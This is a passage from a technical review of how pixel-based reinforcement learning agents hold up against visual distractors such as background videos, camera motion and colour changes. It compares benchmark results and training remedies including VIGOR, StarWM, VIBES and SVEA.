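How well each agent performs on the clean tasks also affects the ranking. The fairest comparison is between VIGOR and TD-MPC2, because VIGOR is built on TD-MPC2 and learns the clean tasks almost as quickly and as well. Nearly all of the 179 points between them should reflect robustness. A score of 268 on Finger Spin lowers DreamerV3's average, but Park and colleagues say it performs poorly on that task even without disturbances. SimGRL averages only 206 on Cheetah Run, with a standard deviation of 26 across all disturbances,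 while TD-MPC2 averages 318 with a standard deviation of 243. A low score that hardly varies suggests that SimGRL's cheetah never learned to run fast, so its retention on that task would probably be high despite the low score.

Some single disturbances also lower scores more than the average suggests. In the hard versions tested by Park and colleagues, TD-MPC2's normalised score was about 0.32 with a new background colour or light colour and about 0.05 with a video. If its clean score was 0.9, it retained about 36% and 6% of that score, respectively. SimGRL did best on the hard videos, scoring about 0.79, although VIGOR beats it on average.

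Each combination makes up only a fourteenth of the mean, so an agent that scored 900 under 13 of them and 50 under the hard videos would still average 839. Someone who plans to use an agent in front of moving backgrounds would learn more from the video score alone.

Mild tests can make methods look more alike than they are. On two of the tasks, Park and colleagues compared VIGOR with a version that lacked its two consistency losses, which train it to make similar predictions for altered and unaltered images. The full method led by 133 points at the easy level (864 against 731) and by 259 at the hard level (781 against 522).

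In a separate test, they turned the camera as well as moving it, by up to 27 degrees in the easy version and 72 degrees in the hard one. Every method's performance dropped sharply, and none kept reliable control. In some frames the body was completely out of the picture. Stone and colleagues similarly found that 18 degrees was enough to halve the score. The good averages above are no evidence that an agent can cope with a turned camera, because RL-ViGen's camera disturbance on the Control Suite shifts the view slightly without rotating it.

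The choice of test can matter more than the choice of algorithm. DrQ-v2 averages 626 in the study by Park and colleagues, while Grigsby and Qi's cropping agent averaged 63 when every aspect of the scene changed at once. Both agents train on images randomly shifted by a few pixels, and three of the six tasks are the same. DrQ-v2 is a newer algorithm, but most of its advantage probably comes from a gentler test, which changes one aspect of the scene at a time and includes several mild lighting changes. The cropping agent averaged 440 across the five tests in which Grigsby and Qi changed only one aspect.

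### Changing a single visual setting

A category such as "background" still covers many different changes. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) separated them further, using 34 pairs of training and test scenes. The two scenes in each pair differ in exactly one visual setting. The environment is a side-scrolling platform game in which a character runs and jumps to the right, so the size of the losses can't be applied to a simulated walker. The game is fast to simulate, so they could train ten PPO agents per pair, for 25 million steps each.

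The rules and rewards are the same in both scenes, so the graphics can affect the score only by changing what the agent does. Cherepanov and colleagues express this as

π_g(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) × O_g(o | s)

Here g is the graphics setting, O_g(o | s) is the probability that situation s produces image o, and π(a | o) is the probability that the agent responds to that image with action a. The sum, π_g, gives the probability of each action in each situation under those graphics. Suppose that at the edge of a gap the agent jumps with probability 0.95 against a black background and 0.4 against a purple one. The same network is in effect playing two different strategies, and the difference in score between the scenes comes entirely from the difference between those strategies. The formula holds for agents without memory, like the ones in these tests, which received a single frame at a time.

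The results for the six groups of changes are:

| What changed | Success in the training scene | Success in the test scene | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character's appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21% | 2% |
| Added figures or shapes | 0.81 | 0.56 | 31% | 4% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53% | 30% |
| Colour of the level | 0.86 | 0.32 | 63% | 4% |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80% | 21% |
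| Image filters | 0.83 | 0.11 | 87% | 12% |

Image filters lower the success rate most, while new backgrounds shorten the distance covered most. The rankings differ because success requires a distance of 490 and an ideal run covers only about 500, so a short delay is enough to fail. Removing all colour from the image reduced the distance by 13%, from 499 to 436, and the success rate from 1.00 to 0.02.

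Pixel noise had a similar effect. With strong Gaussian noise over the whole image (a standard deviation of 100, where pixel values run from 0 to 255), agents covered 6% less distance, but their success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.13. The agents could evidently still see enough through this corrupting noise to keep moving, but not enough to finish on time.

The strict threshold may also help explain why lighting looks so harmful here, while Grigsby and Qi's agents kept almost 90% of their return under new lighting. The Control Suite gives a reward at every step, so a walker that performs badly for a few steps loses only a few points. The lighting changes also differ, since the platform game can draw several bright spots over the picture.

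Results vary widely between individual pairs of backgrounds within a group. The success rate of agents trained against plain black fell from 0.90 to 0.07 when they were tested against plain purple. Agents trained in front of one photograph and tested in front of another fell only from 0.94 to 0.85. One possible reason is that the background in this game can scroll as the character runs, so a single photograph may put many different patterns behind the same obstacle.

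The order of the groups may not hold in general, because Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a trial run with the same kind of agent, to include both mild and severe failures, and only one pair tests the colour of the level. They also report each agent's best value from any point in training, separately for each measure and scene, so the test scores are higher than an ordinary final agent would achieve.

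Even these favourable scores can be worse than those of an agent that ignores the screen. A policy that always runs right and jumps finishes the level in 59% of episodes, although its return is very low because every jump loses points. The trained agents finished only 16% of episodes under new lighting effects and 11% with image filters. Besides depriving the agents of useful information, the unfamiliar images led them to take actions that were worse for finishing the level than a fixed routine.

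## How much does training with varied backgrounds help?

Varying the backgrounds during training is the obvious remedy for an agent that fails in front of unfamiliar ones. With standard algorithms, this helps a great deal when only the background varies, but much less when the camera also moves and the colours change.

### Training on more videos

Stone and colleagues trained SAC and QT-Opt agents for 500,000 steps with one kind of distractor throughout. For background distractors, they replaced the whole background, using up to 60 videos, and tested the agents on those videos and on 30 unseen ones. The table shows retention for agents with random crops, averaged over six tasks, at a camera or colour severity of 0.2 or with eight background videos. A still distractor changes only between episodes.

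| What varied | SAC, still | SAC, moving | QT-Opt, still | QT-Opt, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 58% | 45% | 57% | 52% |
| Colours | 64% | 71% | 92% | 91% |
| Background | 46% | 81% | 54% | 83% |

Training with variations helped most when the background changed. In the zero-shot test, blending in a video at less than 10% strength halved the best agents' scores. Agents trained with moving videos lost less than a fifth of their score with the video at full strength, though they were probably tested on the same videos they trained with. Training with camera changes helped only a little at a severity of 0.2, since the best clean-trained agents also kept about half their score there. Training with changing colours brought no improvement.

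As the number of training videos increased, scores on those videos fell, while scores on unseen videos rose and then levelled off. The likely reason is that an agent can memorise a few backgrounds but not many. Training lasts 500 episodes, so an agent with two videos gets about 250 episodes with each, perhaps enough to learn what the body looks like against each background separately, while an agent with 60 videos gets only about eight episodes with each. Ignoring the background then becomes the better strategy, because whatever the agent learns in one episode applies in all the others. This strategy is harder to learn, so scores on the training videos drop, but it also works on new videos.

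The levelling off could mean that the extra videos contain little that is new, or that the algorithms can't make use of them. Evidence for the second explanation comes from Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*, who trained three other methods on 2 or 60 videos from the same collection and tested them on 30 unseen ones. Besides CURL, these were PSE, which groups observations that call for similar future actions, and CoRe, which uses a memory to predict a compact representation of the next image. Averaged over six tasks, the returns after 500,000 steps are:

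| Method | 2 training videos | 60 training videos |
|---|---|---|
| CURL | 593 | 525 |
| PSE | 734 | 719 |
| CoRe | 665 | 855 |

Only CoRe benefited from training on 60 background videos instead of two. PSE scored about the same with either set, and CURL got worse, mainly because its score for catching a ball in a cup fell from 580 to 220. Longer training did not make up for the lack of variety for CoRe. After a million steps on two videos it scored only 682, well below its score after 500,000 steps on 60.

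### Why moving backgrounds train better agents

When the background was the only distractor, agents did much better if it moved. With eight videos, movement raised retention from 46% to 81% for SAC and from 54% to 83% for QT-Opt. Movement made no clear difference in the zero-shot test, so its benefit must come from what the agent learns during training.

A still background changes once per episode, so an agent sees at most 500 different pictures in 500 episodes, while a moving one changes at almost every step. Stone and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of moving backgrounds explains the higher scores of agents trained with them.

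With still backgrounds, the critic may also learn to associate a picture with the rewards from a single episode. If each clip has 70 frames, eight clips supply 560 pictures, and a typical picture appears in only about one of the 500 episodes. If the walker falls in the one episode with a fountain behind it, the critic may learn to predict low rewards whenever that fountain appears. With moving backgrounds, each clip plays in about 60 episodes, some good and some bad, so its frames are poor predictors of how an episode will go.

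Camera movement did not help. At both severities in Stone and colleagues' benchmark, 0.1 and 0.2, retention was 5 to 13 percentage points higher with a still camera than with a drifting one for every algorithm with random crops. The agent judges speed by comparing consecutive frames, and a drifting camera makes a motionless body appear to move, whereas a background video doesn't change the body's position in the picture.

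### Driving videos on 14 tasks

Luo and colleagues tested seven methods on 14 pixel-based tasks, with five seeds for each combination of task and background. Their backgrounds came from driving videos, in grey or in colour. Averaging their published ID returns over the tasks gives:

| Method | Clean | Grey video | Colour video | Grey image | Colour image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 600 | 597 |
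| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 607 | 623 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 424 | 444 |
| DBC-normed | 692 | 481 | 470 | 527 | 543 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 644 | 675 |
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 676 | 706 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 595 | 625 |

SAC, DeepMDP, MICo and SimSR did almost as well with a grey video as in the clean scene. RAP lost 9% but still had the highest average. DBC and DBC-normed, which are designed to ignore distractors, lost 44% and 31% respectively.

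SAC's average loss of 3% combines large changes in both directions. In one task, a small ball has to reach a target, and everything except the background takes up only about 20 of the image's 7,056 pixels. SAC scored 327 on this task in the clean scene and 884 with a grey video. The clean score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 556, which suggests that some of the five agents learned the task and others did not. Excluding this task, SAC's average falls from 702 in the clean scene to 636 with the video, a loss of 9%. On Cheetah Run, its score fell from 577 to 360.

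Scores for grey and colour video were similar only when the backgrounds were familiar. When Luo and colleagues switched to unseen videos, returns dropped much more in colour than in grey. They plot these returns but don't tabulate them. The body keeps its own colours in both settings, so an encoder can probably find it by colour alone against a grey video. Against a colour video, the encoder has to rely more on shape or movement, and a new clip may contain objects of the same colour as the body.

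Plain SAC, which has no behavioural metric, also lost little performance when it moved from familiar to unseen grey videos. Luo and colleagues therefore question whether grey video, the usual test for such metrics, shows any need for them, because a metric can add little to an agent that already copes with the distractor.

All seven methods struggled with unseen still images, as might be expected after training with a single picture. Stone and colleagues changed the still background every episode, which prepares agents much better for new backgrounds. The two studies use "static" or "fixed" for quite different kinds of training.

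In an ID test, most methods lost around a tenth or more of their clean return even when the background was a single unchanging picture. Some pictures may hide a thin limb or a small ball better than others. With only five pictures for each task and method, one difficult picture can lower the average considerably.

DBC's results show how hard it is to compare scores between papers. Its published score on Walker Walk with driving videos is 550. Srivastava and colleagues ran the published code with two videos from a more varied collection and got 158. Differences in code or settings probably matter at least as much here as the choice of video, because Luo and colleagues used driving videos, trained for longer and got only 147, even though their agents faced the same videos in training and testing.

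### Why clean-trained agents still collapse

In the study by Luo and colleagues, SAC kept 97% of its clean return in front of grey videos, while agents trained on a clean scene lost most of theirs when a video appeared. These results don't conflict, because only the agents in front of grey videos had a chance to learn to ignore videos during training.

Stone and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they ran both tests with the same algorithms, tasks and video collection. For QT-Opt with random crops, a faint video shown only in the test did more harm than eight moving videos shown at full strength from the start of training, so the zero-shot failure can't be due to the video hiding the body.

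Training with distractors does not guarantee a good policy, however, and an agent that learns from recorded data can't collect more when the recordings lack variety. Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) built the *DMC-VB* dataset for this case. It contains recordings of policies of different skill levels performing walking and navigation tasks, with still and moving visual distractors. Each image comes with the true state, so researchers can compare agents trained on images with agents trained on states. The agents trained on images did much worse. Training the encoder separately beforehand did not generally close the gap, although it helped when recordings of skilled behaviour were scarce and the encoder could also learn from less skilled behaviour.

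### When distractors combine

A robot outdoors may face a moving background, a shaking camera and changing colours all at once. If the three acted independently, each would remove a fixed share of whatever return the others had left, and their retentions would multiply. For QT-Opt with random crops and moving distractors, at the medium settings in the first table, this gives

0.52 × 0.91 × 0.83 = 0.39

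but the measured retention was 0.13. Stone and colleagues made 16 such comparisons, covering four agents, two severities and still or moving distractors. The measured retention was below the product in every one, and the shortfall was generally larger when the distractors moved.

Accounting for the score of a blind agent makes the shortfall even larger. If such an agent earned a tenth of the clean return, the three retentions above that floor would be 0.47, 0.90 and 0.81, and their product would be 0.34. The measured retention above the floor would be only 0.03.

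The experiments don't show why distractors do more harm together, but one of several plausible explanations is that each distractor removes a cue that would have helped with the others. The agent can still recognise the body by its colour if only the camera moves, or by its usual place in the picture if only the colours change. When the camera and colours both change in front of a video, neither cue is reliable, and the video adds other moving shapes.

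Another possibility is that learning fails once the combined difficulty passes some threshold. An agent that rarely earns reward collects little experience of doing the task well, which makes it harder for its encoder to learn to locate the body, so its behaviour stays poor. Two distractors that each slow learning slightly might together stop it altogether. SAC's failure on the sparse version of Cartpole Swingup under strong irrelevant noise looks like the same problem.

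The number of combinations also grows quickly. Eight videos with ten clearly different camera views and five colour schemes make 400 scenes, and an agent with 500 episodes would see each about once. If the number of combinations is the main problem, longer training should help. It did for CoRe, whose average return under the same medium distractors rose from 480 after 500,000 steps to 684 after a million. Srivastava and colleagues did not report results for SAC or QT-Opt after the same longer training, which alone may not have been enough for them.

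SAC with random crops quickly loses its performance when distractors are present. The easy setting uses camera and colour severities of 0.1 and four videos, and the medium setting uses severities of 0.2 and eight videos, with all distractors moving.

| Task | Clean | Easy | Medium | Medium, without crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup Catch | 962 | 366 | 139 | 102 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 843 | 297 | 192 | 175 |
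| Cheetah Run | 515 | 198 | 14 | 57 |
| Finger Spin | 976 | 338 | 63 | 1 |
| Reacher Easy | 962 | 173 | 93 | 103 |
| Walker Walk | 762 | 249 | 31 | 78 |
| Mean | 836 | 270 | 89 | 86 |

A mean of 89 is 11% of the clean return, but little of it reflects skill, since agents in this setting barely outperformed Stone and colleagues' blind agent. Random crops raised SAC's clean score by 571 points but its medium score by only 3. CoRe scored 684, so the images still contained much of the information needed for the tasks, and SAC's low score is mainly a failure of learning.

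The advantage of moving distractors also disappears in the medium setting. SAC with random crops scored 182 with still distractors and 270 with moving ones in the easy setting, but 113 and 89 in the medium setting. This may be because the camera drifts more there, and drift hurt performance even when the camera was the only distractor.

### The combined benchmark in late 2026

Freed and colleagues published results on the easy setting with moving distractors in November 2026. Their method, VIBES, learns a world model that predicts rewards and its own next representation without reconstructing images. They trained it for 500,000 steps with four videos and tested it on four unseen ones, with five seeds on each of six tasks. They ran some of the competing methods themselves and copied the other scores from older papers.

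| Method | Mean return | Source of the score | Backgrounds in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | Freed and colleagues | Four unseen videos |
| HRSSM | 599 | Freed and colleagues | Four unseen videos |
| CoRe | 586 | Srivastava and colleagues | Probably unseen videos |
| CURL | 391 | Srivastava and colleagues | Probably unseen videos |
| QT-Opt, random crops | 343 | Stone and colleagues | Not stated |
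| DreamerV3 | 277 | Freed and colleagues | Four unseen videos |
| RSAC (SAC with memory) | 275 | Srivastava and colleagues | Probably unseen videos |
| SAC, random crops | 270 | Stone and colleagues | Not stated |
| QT-Opt, two crops per image | 265 | Stone and colleagues | Not stated |
| SAR | 173 | Freed and colleagues | Four unseen videos |
| DBC | 68 | Freed and colleagues | Four unseen videos |

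Freed and colleagues describe all the scores as results on held-out backgrounds, but the older papers don't fully support this. Stone and colleagues used unseen videos when the background was the only distractor, but don't say whether they did in the combined benchmark. Srivastava and colleagues report scores from validation environments, so their agents probably faced unseen videos. In their background-only tests, those videos came from a set of 30, not four.

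This uncertainty casts little doubt on VIBES's lead over the older methods. If the copied SAC and QT-Opt scores come from videos seen in training, the comparison favours those methods, because agents trained on only a few videos do much better on those than on new ones. Even so, VIBES is more than 350 points ahead. The order of HRSSM and CoRe is less certain, because only 13 points separate them and their tests may have used different backgrounds.

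Freed and colleagues ran both VIBES and HRSSM themselves, and VIBES's mean score was significantly higher (p = 0.022). This lead depends heavily on one task, Reacher Easy, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a randomly placed target. VIBES scored 930 on it and HRSSM 598, and it is the only task on which the two differ significantly. Over the other five tasks, VIBES averaged 655 and HRSSM 599. On Walker Walk, VIBES scored 574, significantly less than CoRe's 744 and CURL's 678.

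DreamerV3's 277 is not directly comparable with the 635 it averaged in the zero-shot tests by Park and colleagues. Those tests changed only one aspect of the scene at a time, whereas here the background, colours and camera all changed together during training, so the agent had to learn the task itself under those conditions. It scored 547 on Walker Walk but only 33 on Finger Spin and 103 on catching the ball.

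The ranking from the easy setting also doesn't show how much stronger distractors would lower VIBES's score. Doubling the camera and colour severities and the number of videos lowered scores by 67% for SAC with random crops, 43% for CURL and 18% for CoRe.

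## Which training methods reduce the damage from visual distractors?

In the medium setting of the combined benchmark, CoRe scored more than seven times as high as SAC with random crops, so the training method matters a great deal even with the same distractors. Remedies also help explain why agents fail, because if adding one component restores much of the lost return, the failure probably involved whatever that component changes.

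### What shifting the picture fixes

A random shift adds a four-pixel border to an 84-by-84 training image, then cuts out an 84-by-84 window at a random position. There are 9 × 9 = 81 possible windows, so one recorded frame gives 81 slightly different images with the same action and reward. Random cropping does much the same by cutting a window out of a larger image. With either method, the encoder can't rely on exact pixel positions to recognise a frame it has already processed.

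Cropping tripled SAC's average return on clean tasks, where memorised pixel positions seem to be a major obstacle, but it hardly helped under the medium distractors. Cropping shifts the image but keeps its background and colours, so it doesn't train the encoder to ignore either. The colour filters that Grigsby and Qi tested do train it to ignore colours, which probably explains why they helped so much on new floors.

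### Blending in photographs

A stronger alteration mixes an unrelated picture into the training image:

altered image = (1 - δ) × training image + δ × photograph

For VIGOR, Park and colleagues set δ to 0.5 and took the photographs from Places, a collection of ten million scene images. The formula applies to every pixel, including those of the body, so it halves the contrast of the original image and adds false edges everywhere. The action and the reward stay the same, which encourages the encoder to ignore the photograph.

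Blending can also disrupt training, because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. Suppose the reward is 0.9, the discount is 0.99, and the critic's estimate for the next situation is 80 when the image is clean but 60 when a photograph is blended over it. The training target is then 80.1 with the clean image and 60.3 with the blended one. The critic would receive contradictory targets for the same pose, and its errors would feed into later targets.

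SVEA, a method that Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2021, avoids this by altering only the image whose value the critic is estimating:

loss = ½ (Q(o, a) - y)² + ½ (Q(õ, a) - y)², where y = r + γ Q̄(o′, a′)

In this formula, o is the ordinary training image, õ is the same image after a strong alteration such as blending, a is the action, r is the reward and γ is the discount. Q is the critic, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of it. Q̄ estimates the value of the policy's next action a′ given the next image o′, which is not strongly altered. The critic's estimates for o and õ therefore share one stable target. In the example, the critic learns to output 80.1 with or without the photograph. The actor trains only on images without the strong alteration.

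In the zero-shot tests by Park and colleagues, SVEA averaged 100 points more than DrQ-v2, which augments its training images only by shifting them. This supports the view that unfamiliar scenes hurt agents largely because training did not require their networks to ignore such changes.

### Is the test still unseen?

Blending natural pictures into training images makes them resemble the test images. The zero-shot background test of Stone and colleagues uses this kind of blend, but only on the background. RL-ViGen's test replaces the background with natural footage. An agent trained with photographs has not seen those videos, but it has seen natural textures around and on top of its body. For this agent, these tests are therefore closer to an OOD test, with new examples of a familiar kind.

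Park and colleagues argue that VIGOR's robustness does not depend on which alteration is used. They trained agents with two other alterations in place of the photographs and tested them on Finger Spin, Cheetah Run and Walker Walk. One alteration passes the image through a random filter, which changes its colours and textures but adds no new objects. The other treats the image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns and deletes some of them. Both versions kept strong zero-shot scores overall.

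The results for individual disturbances weaken this reply. The version with random filters did well when the test changed colours, but its score dropped sharply with background videos. Averaging over all seven kinds of disturbance hides much of that drop. Filters that change colours also resemble the colour test, just as photographs resemble the natural-video test. Park and colleagues published only overall results for the wave-pattern version, so those results can't show whether the reply is right.

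The reply therefore shows that VIGOR can cope with many changes without training on photographs, but it doesn't show this for background videos, where the objection matters most. Someone who knows that a robot will work in front of moving scenery has good reason to train it with photographs, but should expect less protection against changes that look like neither photographs nor colour filters.

### Why does reconstruction favour the background?

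Some world models learn their representation by reconstruction. An encoder compresses the image, and a decoder has to redraw the image from the result. A common loss adds up the squared errors over all pixels:

L_image = Σₚ (ôₚ - oₚ)²

where oₚ is the true value of pixel p and ôₚ the redrawn value. Every pixel counts equally, whether or not it matters to the task. Suppose a triangle covers 53 pixels of a 64-by-64 image and the background covers the other 4,043. Drawing the triangle entirely wrong, with an error of 0.8 in each pixel, adds 34 to the loss. An error of only 0.1 in each background pixel adds 40. The model can therefore gain more by slightly improving a large background than by drawing the triangle at all.

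Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, built a test environment for this problem. An agent's actions change the colour, size and type of a shape that covers between 1% and 21% of the image. The shape's position and the video frame behind it change at random at every step. There is no reward, so only the model's own training losses can favour the shape. After training, the researchers fitted small networks, called probes, to predict the shape's properties from the model's representation.

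A probe on DreamerV3, which reconstructs its images, identified the type of shape 69% of the time, against 25% by chance. The representation also encoded the shape's position almost exactly, although the position was random and useless for prediction. In a variant with 20 backgrounds, a probe identified the background 82% of the time. The representation thus kept information about the background while losing part of what the agent controlled. It kept colour almost perfectly, so reconstruction does not discard every property of a small object.

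Reconstruction hurts performance when the clutter is present during training. Before a zero-shot test, the model trains on a clean scene whose background hardly changes and is easy to reconstruct. That probably explains why DreamerV3 did slightly better than TD-MPC2, which has no decoder, in Park and colleagues' zero-shot tests.

### StarWM limits where reconstruction applies

StarWM keeps the decoder but separates the body from the background before either reaches the world model. Its encoder divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid. Four attention maps then each spread a total weight of 1 over the 64 cells. In simplified form, map n gives cell l the weight

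Aₙₗ = exp(qₙ · kₗ / √C) / Σⱼ exp(qₙ · kⱼ / √C)

where kₗ is a vector that describes cell l, qₙ is a learned vector that determines what map n picks out, and C is the length of these vectors. The world model receives only the features that the maps collect. To redraw the image, the decoder combines two sources:

F = M × F_body + (1 - M) × F_rest

M is the total weight on a cell, capped at 1. F_body comes from the world model, and F_rest comes from a separate network that is not used to predict the future. Errors in reconstructing the background now mostly train that separate network.

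This only works if the maps settle on the body, so StarWM trains them with two further losses:

L = L_Dreamer + λ₁ ‖φ(eₜ, eₜ₊₁) - aₜ‖² + λ₂ L_contrast + β L_rest

L_Dreamer is DreamerV3's usual losses, including reconstruction. The vector eₜ holds the features that the maps collect at time t. The network φ infers the action aₜ from two consecutive sets of features, which it can do only if the maps cover something that the action moves. L_contrast is low when features from consecutive frames are more alike than features from unrelated frames. L_rest limits how much information the separate background network can carry, and λ₁, λ₂ and β are weights. A stop-gradient, which passes values forward but blocks training corrections on the way back, keeps the reconstruction loss from moving the maps.

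Zhang and colleagues tested whether that block is necessary. On Walker Walk with random video frames in the background, the full method scored 873. It scored 181 without the block, and 135 with the block but without the two losses that guide the maps. On Cheetah Run, the largest weight in the first map was 0.94 for the full method and 0.02 without the block, which is almost an even spread over 64 cells. Letting the reconstruction loss train the maps made them cover the whole picture, which is unusually direct evidence for the bias.

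A video that plays in order also looks similar from one frame to the next, so L_contrast, one of the guiding losses, can favor maps that follow the video. The table gives returns averaged over six Control Suite tasks. In the StarWM-R version, the maps must also help predict the reward. R2-Dreamer is a world model without a decoder.

| Method | Video frames in order | Video frames at random |
|---|---|---|
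| DreamerV3 | 165 | 247 |
| R2-Dreamer | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM-R | 538 | 542 |

All the agents drew on one pool of 100 clips for most tasks, with three seeds per task, but they trained for three million steps with ordered frames and one million with random frames. The table is therefore better for comparing methods within a column than for comparing the two kinds of video. R2-Dreamer's low score with random frames shows that removing the decoder is not enough by itself. Its training relies on regularities over time, which random frames remove from the background.

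Reward prediction helped most where the important object was hard to find without it. On Cartpole Swingup with ordered frames, StarWM without reward prediction scored 309, and its maps drifted to the ends of the track. With reward prediction, the maps marked the cart and pole, and the score rose to 771.

### VIBES asks only for what predicts reward

Freed and colleagues train VIBES's world model, which has no decoder, to maximise

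L = E Σₜ [ log( p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / q(sₜ | s₍<ₜ₎, o₍<ₜ₎, a₍<ₜ₎) ) + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the representation at time t, oₜ the image, aₜ the action and rₜ the reward. The subscript "<t" means everything before time t, and E is the average over recorded experience. The last term is high when the representation predicts the reward well.

The first term compares two predictions of the next representation. The world model p uses only the previous representation and action, while a second network q, called the adversary, also uses all the earlier images. If p assigns a probability density of 2 to the representation that actually follows and q assigns 5, the term is log(2/5) = -0.92. The gap indicates that the representation lost something useful from the earlier images, or that the world model had not yet learned to use the information the representation kept. With an ideal adversary,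 the average of this term is at most zero. It reaches zero when the representation holds everything in the history that helps predict the next representation and the world model predicts perfectly.

This formula does not penalise an encoder for keeping too much, so a representation that stored the whole video would also satisfy it. The pressure to drop distractors comes from the encoder's design. The encoder outputs a vector of 50 numbers with an average length fixed at 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise hides fine detail, which limits how much information the vector can carry, so the encoder does better to keep what the loss requires. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this part of the explanation.

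The experiment compared the full method with one version that lacked the adversarial term and another that reconstructed pixels instead. All three were trained and evaluated in the easy setting of the combined benchmark.

| Task | VIBES | Without the adversarial term | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup Catch | 844 | 593 | 144 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 696 | 658 | 543 |
| Cheetah Run | 489 | 436 | 469 |
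| Finger Spin | 670 | 469 | 347 |
| Reacher Easy | 930 | 925 | 360 |
| Walker Walk | 574 | 556 | 639 |
| Mean | 701 | 606 | 417 |

Without the adversarial term, the method keeps about two thirds of its 284-point gain over reconstruction. That version uses self-prediction and reward prediction, the combination that also did well against irrelevant noisy inputs. The adversarial term adds the other 95 points, mostly on the ball and finger tasks. Freed and colleagues suggest that the term matters when a single image does not show the whole state, for instance because the distractors hide part of the body.

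Reconstruction did the most damage on Ball in Cup Catch and Reacher Easy, where the agent has to locate a small ball or target. It did little or none on Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, where the body is larger. This pattern fits the argument about pixel area, although Freed and colleagues don't settle when reconstruction remains competitive. Network design also matters, because the version with reconstruction still scored 140 points more than DreamerV3.

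### VIGOR matches predictions from clean and altered images

StarWM and VIBES help an agent learn while distractors are present. VIGOR prepares an agent that trains on a clean scene for changes it will meet later. It shifts every training image and also blends a photograph into half of them. The encoder turns each image into a vector, and the world model predicts three steps ahead from there. The main loss compares those predictions with the images that actually followed:

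L_pred = Σₕ ‖ẑₜ₊ₕ - sg(zₜ₊ₕ)‖², where ẑₜ₊ₕ = d(ẑₜ₊ₕ₋₁, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁)

The starting vector ẑₜ encodes the image at time t, which includes a photograph in half of the cases. The world model d predicts one step at a time, for h from 1 to 3, with less weight on later steps. The target zₜ₊ₕ encodes the later image, shifted but without a photograph, and sg marks a stop-gradient. If the photograph influenced the prediction, the prediction would miss the target.

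A further loss acts on the encoder alone:

L_enc = ‖z̃ₜ / ‖z̃ₜ‖ - sg(zₜ / ‖zₜ‖)‖²

Here z̃ₜ is the encoding of an image with a photograph and zₜ is the encoding of the same image without one. Both vectors are divided by their lengths, so only their directions have to agree.

Park and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed on Cartpole Swingup and Reacher Easy. The table shows zero-shot returns averaged over all disturbances.

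| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 823 |
| Shifts only, no photographs | 690 |
| Shifts and photographs in every image | 516 |
| Photographs in every image, no shifts | 399 |
| Without the prediction loss | 734 |
| Without the encoder loss | 770 |
| Without either loss | 627 |

Agents trained with strong augmentation of every sample and no shifts reached only 48% of the full method's score. The standard deviation across their results was about as large as the mean, which suggests that some agents learned the tasks and others did not. The low score is thus largely a failure to learn, as in the ID tests, and more exposure to distractors made it worse. The proportion of images with photographs matters less as long as some images have none. The agent scored 795 with photographs in a fifth of the images and 732 with photographs in two thirds.

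The last row's score is exactly TD-MPC2's average on these two tasks, and the same match appears in the paper's robot-arm results. The version without either loss is therefore probably plain TD-MPC2, which never trains on photographs. If so, the table does not show how an agent would do with photographs in half of its images and neither matching loss, and the 196-point gap between the first and last rows combines the effects of the photographs and the losses. The rows that lack only one loss show that, when the other is present, the prediction loss adds about 89 points and the encoder loss about 52.

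VIGOR also works with a different world model, DreamerV3, where it raised the average zero-shot return from 635 to 768. This version of DreamerV3 still reconstructs its images, but its decoder has to redraw the scene without the photograph, so reconstruction trains the model to remove the clutter.

### How do errors grow over several predicted steps?

TD-MPC2 chooses an action by testing many candidate sequences of three actions in its world model. It executes the first action of the best sequence, then encodes the next image and plans again. If a strange background gives it the wrong starting vector, every candidate starts from the wrong place. Let eₕ be the error after h predicted steps, g the factor by which the model stretches an existing error, and δ the new error it adds at each step. A simple description is

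eₕ₊₁ = g eₕ + δ

Suppose the initial prediction error is e₀ = 0.1, and each step multiplies the error by g and adds δ = 0.02. With g = 1.2, the error is 0.25 after three steps and about 3 after 15. With g = 0.8, it stays at 0.1. The growth therefore depends on the learned model, and training can reduce it. VIGOR's prediction loss does so directly by penalising the error at each of the three steps.

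In StarWM's test world, Zhang and colleagues repeated the probes after each model had predicted 15 steps without new images. Accuracy on the type of shape fell from 69% to 29%, close to chance, for DreamerV3, but only from 99.9% to 99.6% for StarWM. DreamerV3's actor trains on imagined sequences like these, so the errors can affect its policy even though the agent does not plan ahead when it acts.

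When world-model agents fail in unfamiliar scenes, a bad encoding seems to cause most of the damage by itself, rather than through errors that grow over later predictions. Park and colleagues argue that these agents are more vulnerable than agents without a world model, because a bad encoding passes through several predictions. But in their zero-shot tests, TD-MPC2 averaged only 27 points less than DrQ-v2, which has no world model, and DreamerV3 averaged slightly more than either.

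The explanation fits the failures in training better. SimGRL, another agent without a world model, blends photographs into every sample and averages 809 on the two tasks in the table above, where VIGOR with photographs in every image scored 516. SimGRL also differs in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Park and colleagues also trained VIGOR on Finger Spin with horizons of three, five and ten steps. Longer horizons slowed learning but led to similar final returns. These returns were measured during training on the clean scene, so they don't show how the horizon affects an agent when distractors appear.

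### What the remedies cost

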